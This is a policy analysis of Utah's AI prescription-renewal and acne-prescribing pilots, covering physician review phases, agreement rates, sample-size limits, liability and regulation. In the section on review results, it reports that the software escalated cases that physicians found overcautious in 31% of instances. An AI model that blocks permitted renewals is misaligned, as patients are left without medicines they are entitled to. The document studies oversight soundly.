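The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The drug list has about 190 common medicines and no controlled substances. It includes rivaroxaban, apixaban and metformin, whose safety depends partly on the kidneys. The software can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. A request goes through these steps:

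1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician.
3. It interviews the patient about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness, and any monitoring blood tests. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* adds that a First Databank product screens for drug interactions.
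4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.
5. The pharmacist receives the renewal with a label that identifies it as AI-generated, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Suppose the 82-year-old woman asks to renew her 20 mg of rivaroxaban. Her bottle and her Surescripts record both show 20 mg, so she passes the first two steps. Those steps confirm what a doctor prescribed but don't check whether the dose still suits her kidneys. The interview covers blood tests, but she may not know her creatinine. The software can't reduce her dose, so it should escalate the request. The software might handle the erythromycin better, because Surescripts can show a prescription from another clinic that a hospital's own medication list would miss.

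Drug Topics (2026) points out that the software can't take the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, but the pharmacist can. Checking the patient's kidney function, however, requires a laboratory test.

### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | Share of renewal decisions that physicians review | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
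| 2 | Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% | Monthly, afterwards |

The agreement for Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah requires that every decision in the second phase "undergo retrospective review by licensed physicians", and sampling starts only in the third. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

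The state has since changed when the second phase begins. The original agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now enters that phase separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

Only the first phase is joint approval in the strict sense, because in later phases any review comes after the prescription is issued. In the third phase, most renewals get no physician review, although a pharmacist still dispenses them.

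The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next stage, including how often the software approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no minimum for either rate. By contrast, Legion Health, which runs a similar Utah pilot for psychiatric medicines, needs an agreement rate above 98% to leave its first phase, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

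Utah's plan goes directly from requiring a physician to approve every prescription to requiring no approval before dispensing. The daGOAT trial used an intermediate arrangement. Its algorithm predicted which transplant patients were at risk of severe graft-versus-host disease, in which donated immune cells attack the patient's body, and prescribed them a preventive drug unless a physician vetoed it. A veto lets a physician stop treatment before it starts, but silence counts as approval, as it does under the Shanghai hospital's 30-second limit. Researchers would therefore have to review a sample of the prescriptions that nobody vetoed.

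### The first five months

The state published the first results in May 2026. The percentages below come from Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the last column applies them to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
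| – first physician agreed | 91% of these | 655 |
| – first or second physician agreed | 97% of these | 698 |
| Software escalated the case | 28% of requests | 280 |
| – physician agreed with escalating | 69% of these | 193 |
| – physician found it overcautious | 31% of these | 87 |

Neither outlet gives the number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. A smaller sample makes the 91% result less precise. If the software had recommended 100 renewals, that result would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 84% to 96%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would narrow to about 89% to 93%.

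The rise from 91% to 97% needs careful reading. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, they asked for more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed the case. If a is the first agreement rate and r is the share of disputes in which the second physician sides with the software, then:

final agreement = a + (1 − a) × r

Since r can't be negative, the final figure can't be lower than the first. Here r was about two thirds. Settling each dispute by coin toss would have raised agreement to about 95.5%.

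The 97% is the share of recommendations that at least one physician accepted, so it works like the both-must-block rule, with two physicians as the checkers. To measure how many recommendations both physicians would approve, the second physicians would also have had to review the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved. If they had objected to 5% of those, or about 33, both physicians would have approved 622 of the 720 recommendations, or 86%.

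Whether a pilot advances could depend on which agreement rate is used. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's standard, but 97% would meet the 95% standard that Utah set for a later pilot by Nolla Health.

In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. The rate of agreement between reviewers would be a useful benchmark, because physicians often differ over borderline renewals. To measure it, two physicians would have to assess the same random sample of all requests without seeing each other's answers, because second reviews of disputed cases alone can't show how often physicians agree overall.

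### Who did the reviewing

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The company charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and needs good results to reduce its review costs. The reviewers may well have been conscientious, but a slight tendency to give the software the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases would be enough to change the agreement rate.

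The physicians also judged each renewal on information the software had gathered, so both physicians would probably miss a new diagnosis that it failed to ask about. The requests for laboratory results are therefore among the most informative cases. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the second physician was right to approve without the test or waived one that would have changed the dose.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that tried to break the system found weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

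The physicians found 31% of the escalations overcautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state is not pressing for this change and considers overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget. Waiting also makes sense statistically, because once Doctronic retunes the software, its earlier results will be for a different version, and the change is likely to affect the cases that the old version was unsure about.

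A March 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), criticised Utah's programme for having no plans for independent evaluation or public results. The state has since published results and started an independent review. The review will be most useful if its physicians include renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved, and decide on each case before seeing the software's recommendation.

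### What 250 cases can establish

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^250. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Renewals reviewed, no serious error found | Serious-error rate could still be |
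|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The true rate is probably lower, but 250 cases without a serious error are too few to show that. If the rate were 0.5%, there would still be a 29% chance of finding no serious errors in 250 cases.

Even the 1.2% limit is optimistic. The original threshold was 250 patients, and if each made one request and the software approved 72%, physicians would have seen only 180 recommended renewals, which would raise the limit to about 1.7%. If the physicians also noticed only 70% of serious errors, the limit would be about 2.4%.

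The mix of drugs also matters. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over 190 medicines, each would have between one and two cases. A clean record on allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs would provide almost no evidence about anticoagulant renewals, so advancing each group of medicines separately is an improvement. But if the groups follow the classes in the agreement's drug list, rivaroxaban would be grouped with aspirin and clopidogrel, and the group could still advance with few patients whose dose depends on kidney function. A better rule would require a minimum number of borderline patients taking each high-risk drug.

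The second phase adds much stronger evidence because physicians review another 1,000 patients in full. The third phase detects a general decline in quality well but often misses rare errors. Suppose 10 of 10,000 renewals contain a serious error. A random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample about 60% of the time. Reviewers could find more of these errors by checking every anticoagulant renewal and fewer low-risk ones.

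### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It objected on clinical grounds that a renewal is a medical decision and that a clinician should reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that reassessment could remain on outdated treatment for months or years.

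The next day, state officials declined to suspend the pilot on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the software makes a full assessment and escalates complex cases, and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. They also objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting, and invited it to examine the agreement and escalation rates.

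The reply addresses whether patients were in immediate danger well, but it is weaker on the board's main concern, because the pilot exists to find out whether that physician's review can stop. The board's position also has a weakness. It compares the software with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get now, since clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. A useful comparison would put the same requests through both routes and count the problems each missed.

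The two sides have since set up a joint working group. The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

### Renewing a drug without the blood test

The dispute led to a question that is central to kidney dosing: should the software be allowed to renew a drug without the patient's health record? The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, acknowledges that Surescripts shows what a patient has received but not their creatinine, and that a patient may not mention newly diagnosed kidney disease. It sets out three options:

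- **Required access.** The software could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record, or after the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Encouraged access.** Doctronic would recommend one of these steps, but patients could decline both and give a reason.
- **No change.** The pilot would continue without a new condition.

The office chose the second option. It argued that many renewals already happen without a full record, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own dispensing records. A strict requirement could also exclude the people who most need the service. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Refusing a renewal can also cause harm, for example when a patient runs out of an anticoagulant.

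But the pilot's drug list undermines part of the memorandum's case. The memorandum concedes that changes in kidney function and other test results matter most in managing chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose. It then plays down the risk by saying that the list already excludes the medicines most sensitive to such changes. Yet the list includes metformin, which the memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which creatinine matters, as well as rivaroxaban and apixaban.

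For those two anticoagulants, the office proposed much stricter conditions. The software would ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, recent or planned procedures, and new use of aspirin or drugs like ibuprofen. Any "yes" answer would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days. A physician would reassess kidney function at about day 90 and review the patient twice a year after that. Doctronic would need current laboratory values on file before releasing a renewal. The memorandum includes no equivalent condition for metformin.

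These conditions would help the woman on rivaroxaban, because someone would at least have a recent creatinine result. They would not settle her dose, because that depends on the formula used to estimate kidney function, and the memorandum doesn't specify one. The proposed questions mention aspirin and similar painkillers but not antibiotics, so catching the erythromycin would depend on the general interaction check.

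It is unclear how much of this became binding. The state's slides for the board include improved health-record requirements and a clearer process for certain drugs among the changes to the pilot, but the office's summary of contract changes mentions only the new rule for the second phase and the two removed drugs.

### Nolla Health and new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals, which continue a treatment that a clinician once chose, and let software from Nolla Health choose the first treatment for mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne, selects from eight topical medicines and writes the prescription, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

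Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, and two independent physicians must approve each one, according to the state's FAQ page. For the next 400 patients, physicians review all prescriptions weekly, after the software has sent them. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts this second stage at about 500 patients, based on an interview with the company's medical adviser. After the second stage, physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

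To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians and no missed "hard stops", according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A hard stop is a condition that must block the prescription or send the patient to a physician, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18. A serious adverse event returns the pilot to full human review.

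These rules are clearer than Doctronic's, but 100 patients is a small sample. An observed agreement of 95% would fit a true rate of about 89% to 98%. The test of hard stops is even weaker, because it depends only on the patients who should trigger one. If there were ten such patients and the software caught them all, it could still miss as many as 26% of similar patients in the long run. Nolla could test this more thoroughly by adding simulated patients who are pregnant or have other reasons for exclusion. The company reports more than 96% agreement with doctors in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, but overall agreement can be high even if the software misses several of the few patients it should exclude.

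The small numbers are easier to accept because the drugs are low-risk. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so an unnecessary acne cream does far less harm than a wrong anticoagulant dose. Nolla also consulted the licensing board before the launch, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

The same reasoning limits which drugs the results can apply to. Nolla is exploring prescriptions for birth control, and Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes medicines. Good results with acne cream would show that the software can follow a narrow protocol and that the reporting system works. Each new drug would still need its own first phase, with enough patients with the kidney problems, drug interactions or other conditions that make it dangerous.

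## Who answers for a jointly approved prescription

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States generally has to prove that a clinician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). A jury usually hears experts from each side and decides whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful one would have.

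Other parties can be liable too. Pharmacists owe patients their own duty of care, but states differ on how far it goes beyond filling the order accurately. A hospital generally answers for its employees' negligence, and a patient can also sue it for choosing or configuring software carelessly. A claim against the developer would often rest on product liability, which requires a defect. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. These rules predate joint approval, so applying them to it involves some guesswork.

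### Both approve the dose

Suppose the laboratory reports an eGFR of 53, so the doctor and the AI both approve 20 mg of rivaroxaban for the 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, and she then has a serious bleed.

The doctor is the most likely defendant. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. The AI's approval is therefore not a defence by itself. The woman's lawyer would point to the label, which sets 15 mg for her creatinine clearance of 38. The doctor's expert could cite the June 2026 pharmacy consensus in favour of eGFR. But that consensus requires converting eGFR for body surface area, so a doctor who used the unconverted 53 followed neither the label nor the consensus. The converted figure might have supported 20 mg, depending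 on her height.

She would also have to show that the higher dose probably caused the bleed, because some patients bleed on the right dose. If an error multiplies the bleeding rate by R, it accounts for (R − 1) ÷ R of the bleeds among affected patients, which is more than half only when R is above 2. The New Zealand study of dabigatran, a similar drug, found an R of 2.32 for doses that were too high according to the Cockcroft-Gault formula, so the error would account for 57% of the bleeds. At the low end of the confidence interval, an R of 1.22, it would account for 18%.

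A pharmacist who used the same eGFR to verify the 20 mg dose could face a claim too. The hospital could be liable as the employer of both the prescriber and the pharmacist, and for setting the software to use eGFR if it chose that setting. The developer could reply that the hospital chose the setting and a clinician made the decision.

### The doctor overrides a correct AI

Now suppose the AI recommends 15 mg, the doctor keeps 20 mg, and the woman bleeds. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, failing to use AI is not yet negligent because using it is not yet customary in medicine. But a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information.

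Tacconelli and colleagues tested how potential jurors might react by giving 1,202 US adults a case in which a cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

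| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it. Choosing the standard dose added only 0.29 points. Doctors who rejected a standard dose, the closest match to the woman's doctor, received the lowest rating, though this was still above the midpoint of 4. A sample of 248 German physicians also rated rejecting a standard dose as less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 compared with 6.03). Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts.

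The participants answered online, and the instructions told them that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. Real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case with each other, so the ratings are only a rough guide to verdicts.

The doctor's best defence would be a good reason recorded at the time, such as an earlier stroke on the lower dose. A pharmacist who saw the same warning would have a stronger defence if they had phoned the doctor instead of letting the order through. The hospital might have to explain why it let one doctor overrule a serious warning without a second review. The developer's defence is strongest in this case, though a lawyer could argue that doctors had learned to ignore the software because of its frequent false stops.

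### The doctor follows a wrong AI

In the third case, the doctor plans to prescribe 15 mg, but the AI recommends 20 mg because it compares the eGFR of 53 with the label's cutoff. The doctor switches to 20 mg, and the woman bleeds.

In the jury experiment, participants rated accepting advice to depart from the standard dose about the same as rejecting it (5.16 and 5.03), so following the AI gave the doctor no clear advantage. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, treats it as an open question whether a surgeon who follows flawed advice is negligent.

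The developer is more exposed than in the other two cases, because the software's advice replaced a correct decision. It would probably argue that a trained clinician stood between the software and the patient. Drug makers have a similar defence, because they can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. Whether that defence extends to software is unsettled, and it would be weaker if the screen did not show the doctor which kidney measure the software had used. The hospital's position would depend partly on whether staff had reported the same mistake before. The pharmacist's position would be much the same as in the first case.

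*Augmentation or erosion* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### The AI acts alone

Finally, suppose software like Doctronic's renews the 20 mg without a clinician's review. The doctor who first prescribed the drug could argue that the dose was right at the time. The pharmacist may be the only licensed person to see the renewal before the patient takes the drug, but might not have her creatinine result.

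That leaves the company as the obvious defendant. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. That agreement would not necessarily stop a patient from suing. Stanford Law School notes that Doctronic's terms of service also disclaim liability for the system. It is unsettled whether a court would uphold that disclaimer, and whether it would treat the company as a medical provider or a product maker.

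With hospital autoverification, software replaces the pharmacist's check, but the prescriber still signs the order and remains responsible for it. A pharmacist who never saw the order is hard to blame, so the claim would instead be against the hospital that decided which orders could skip review.

### The FDA's test of independent review

US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency revised on 29 January, explains how it interprets the four conditions for the exemption:

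1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a drug label.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

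Software that warns about combining rivaroxaban with erythromycin can qualify, because the guidance lists drug interaction warnings among its examples. A recommendation of exactly 15 mg is less straightforward, because the third condition rules out a specific treatment directive. The FDA says it will not enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance gives examples of such cases but no test for identifying them. For this woman, the label allows only 15 mg, but the pharmacy consensus might support 20 mg.

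The fourth condition matters most for joint approval. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the required inputs, and the method, data and validation behind its advice. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. For rivaroxaban, the one-line explanation suggested earlier would cover the patient's facts if it also gave the date of the blood test. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments fails the condition because it doesn't show which studies best match the patient.

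Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The FDA considers automation bias and the level of automation too. A clinician can lack time even when the decision isn't urgent. A routine rivaroxaban order can wait, yet the Mayo Clinic pharmacists spent a median of 10 seconds on each order.

The condition also concerns what the software is designed to allow, so a product can qualify even if nobody at a hospital ever opens its explanations. In the UK antibiotic experiment, clinicians opened them only 9% of the time. Meeting the FDA's conditions therefore doesn't show that a clinician reviewed a particular order. It also means the agency doesn't check the software before hospitals use it. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* warns that many generative AI tools could now reach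 clinics without the FDA sign-off they would probably have needed under the earlier policy.

Software that renews prescriptions by itself is harder to fit into the exemption, because no professional reviews its recommendations. The guidance also treats software as a device if it advises patients directly. *The Clinician's Veto*, the 2026 survey of prescribers, reports that the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

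### H.R. 238 and the EU's oversight duties

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill's stated purpose does not cover liability for prescribing errors. Representative David Schweikert introduced it on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors in April 2026, and Modern Action still showed the bill in committee in late August. It will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

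A newer Senate draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which the federal health IT office oversees. The committee invited comments until 1 December 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

The EU's AI Act places duties on those who use and oversee the software as well as on its maker. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

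These duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The 2026 amendment postponed them by a year. Most decision support that counts as a medical device is automatically high-risk because it needs an outside body's assessment, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Some low-risk devices that makers certify themselves may be exempt, and a pending revision of EU device law could narrow the duties further.

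A hospital that gave a pharmacist training and an override button but only 10 seconds to review each order would struggle to show that it was supporting that pharmacist. But Article 14 sets no minimum review time, so regulators or courts would have to decide how much time is enough.

### What 136 prescribers said

*The Clinician's Veto* surveyed 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority about AI that issues prescriptions without individual review. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. The researchers recruited respondents through email lists, and most came from a single university hospital system. The researchers acknowledge that the polarising topic probably attracted some extra negative responses. However, 86% of respondents used AI at work.

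Support for autonomous new prescriptions was at or below 5%, regardless of drug risk or the patient's medical complexity. Support for autonomous renewals of high-risk drugs was equally low. For low-risk renewals, it reached 23.5% for non-complex patients and 14% for complex ones. Even a fairly large sampling bias would be unlikely to hide majority support for autonomous new prescriptions, but the exact percentages may not apply to US prescribers in general.

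About 67% of respondents said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism that sends low-confidence cases to a clinician. The question had no option for rejecting AI prescribing altogether, so some of them may oppose it even with that mechanism.

Respondents disagreed on who should set the confidence threshold for escalation. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that include patients together received 59.5% of the choices, but none had a majority. Only 5.3% chose the AI company.

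The survey then described a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. In two of the four versions, the AI acted without telling the clinician how confident it was. In the other two, it escalated the case, and the clinician agreed and recorded why. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient, each from 0 to 5.

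In every version, respondents on average assigned more responsibility to the three organisations than to the two individuals. The gap was smallest when the AI escalated with low confidence and the clinician agreed. When the AI acted alone, respondents gave the company 0.29 points more responsibility if the AI had been highly confident. When the AI escalated, they gave the clinician 0.16 points less if the AI had been highly confident.

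The comparison between organisations and individuals is a poor guide to how respondents rated clinicians, because patients consistently received the lowest ratings and pulled down the average for individuals. If respondents had given each organisation 3, the clinician 4 and the patient 1, the organisations would have averaged 3 and the individuals 2.5, even though the clinician had the highest rating. The respondents also had a stake in the answer. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

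### A signature without time to check

*The Clinician's Veto* argues that autonomous prescribing is likely to keep at least a nominal clinician sign-off, which would leave clinicians liable for actions they cannot meaningfully verify. In the earlier example of 1,000 prescriptions, the AI alone catches 40 of the 50 flawed ones, and a clinician who reviews the prescriptions independently raises the total to 47. A clinician who signs everything adds no safety, since the total stays at 40, but becomes the first person to blame for the 10 that were missed.

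The pharmacist's signature could even reduce safety by weakening the incentive to fix the system. The developer chooses the kidney formula, and the hospital decides how many orders each pharmacist must handle. A pharmacist can get through 360 orders an hour at 10 seconds each, but only 60 at a minute each, which might allow time to check the weight, diagnosis and blood test. If the pharmacist takes the blame for errors, the hospital has less reason to pay for the slower pace.

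The reply is that a named, licensed person has to be responsible. In Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), a lobbyist for independent physicians argues that a person with health care training must serve as a safety check, especially while the models are new. If a named clinician is responsible, the patient knows whom to question and a licensing board knows whom to discipline. The prospect of liability can also make clinicians check more carefully or refuse to use a bad system. If a company, a hospital and a regulator share responsibility, each can blame the others.

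This is a good argument for naming a clinician, but it assumes that the clinician can act on the responsibility. A doctor can fairly answer for approving 20 mg if they see the woman's creatinine clearance and have time to change the dose. If they see only a green tick and have 200 renewals waiting, they cannot prevent the error, however strong the incentive. Hospitals could also name a senior clinician to answer for the software's settings and the review workload, which affect every order.

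### Shared liability, logs and licences

Shared liability would make each party pay for the part of the error it controlled. Suppose correcting the kidney formula costs a developer $50,000 and prevents $200,000 in harm to patients. The developer has a financial reason to correct it only if it expects to pay more than a quarter of the damages. Hospitals and developers can agree by contract how to divide the cost in advance, but an individual doctor has little power to negotiate such a contract. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians' attitudes, found only four studies that had examined liability, and physicians were divided on whether doctors or developers should be liable.

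*The Clinician's Veto* proposes dividing responsibility by the type of uncertainty. The clinician would answer for the result after choosing among several options supported by the evidence, and the developer would answer for it if the AI acted despite having seen too few similar patients. The rivaroxaban error fits neither category, because software can compare 53 with the wrong cutoff and still produce a result with high confidence.

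However responsibility is divided, a court needs to know what happened. A useful log would record the software version, the kidney function estimate and the formula behind it, the date of the blood test, the advice on the screen, how long the clinician spent on it, and the clinician's decision and reason. It could show that a pharmacist had 10 seconds to review the advice, or that a doctor read a clear warning and ignored it. But a log prevents errors only if someone reviews it and corrects the ones that recur.

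Logs can also encourage clinicians to defer to the AI. If only overrides require a written reason, agreeing is quicker, and the jury experiment suggests it may be legally safer too. The Right to Override Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would protect clinicians from retaliation by employers when they override AI. But lawyers could still obtain override records for malpractice cases, according to Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*. Hospitals could reduce the imbalance between overriding and agreeing by also asking for a brief reason for a random sample of approvals.

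A third approach is to license the AI service itself. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law from a conservative think tank, sets out classes of licence and levels of autonomy, and requires providers to tell patients when an AI is treating them. Iowa lawmakers advanced a bill based on the institute's model legislation in March 2026. Under such a law, the state could revoke the licence after the fourth outcome, in which no clinician reviewed the renewal. The woman would receive compensation only if the provider had insurance or enough money to pay.
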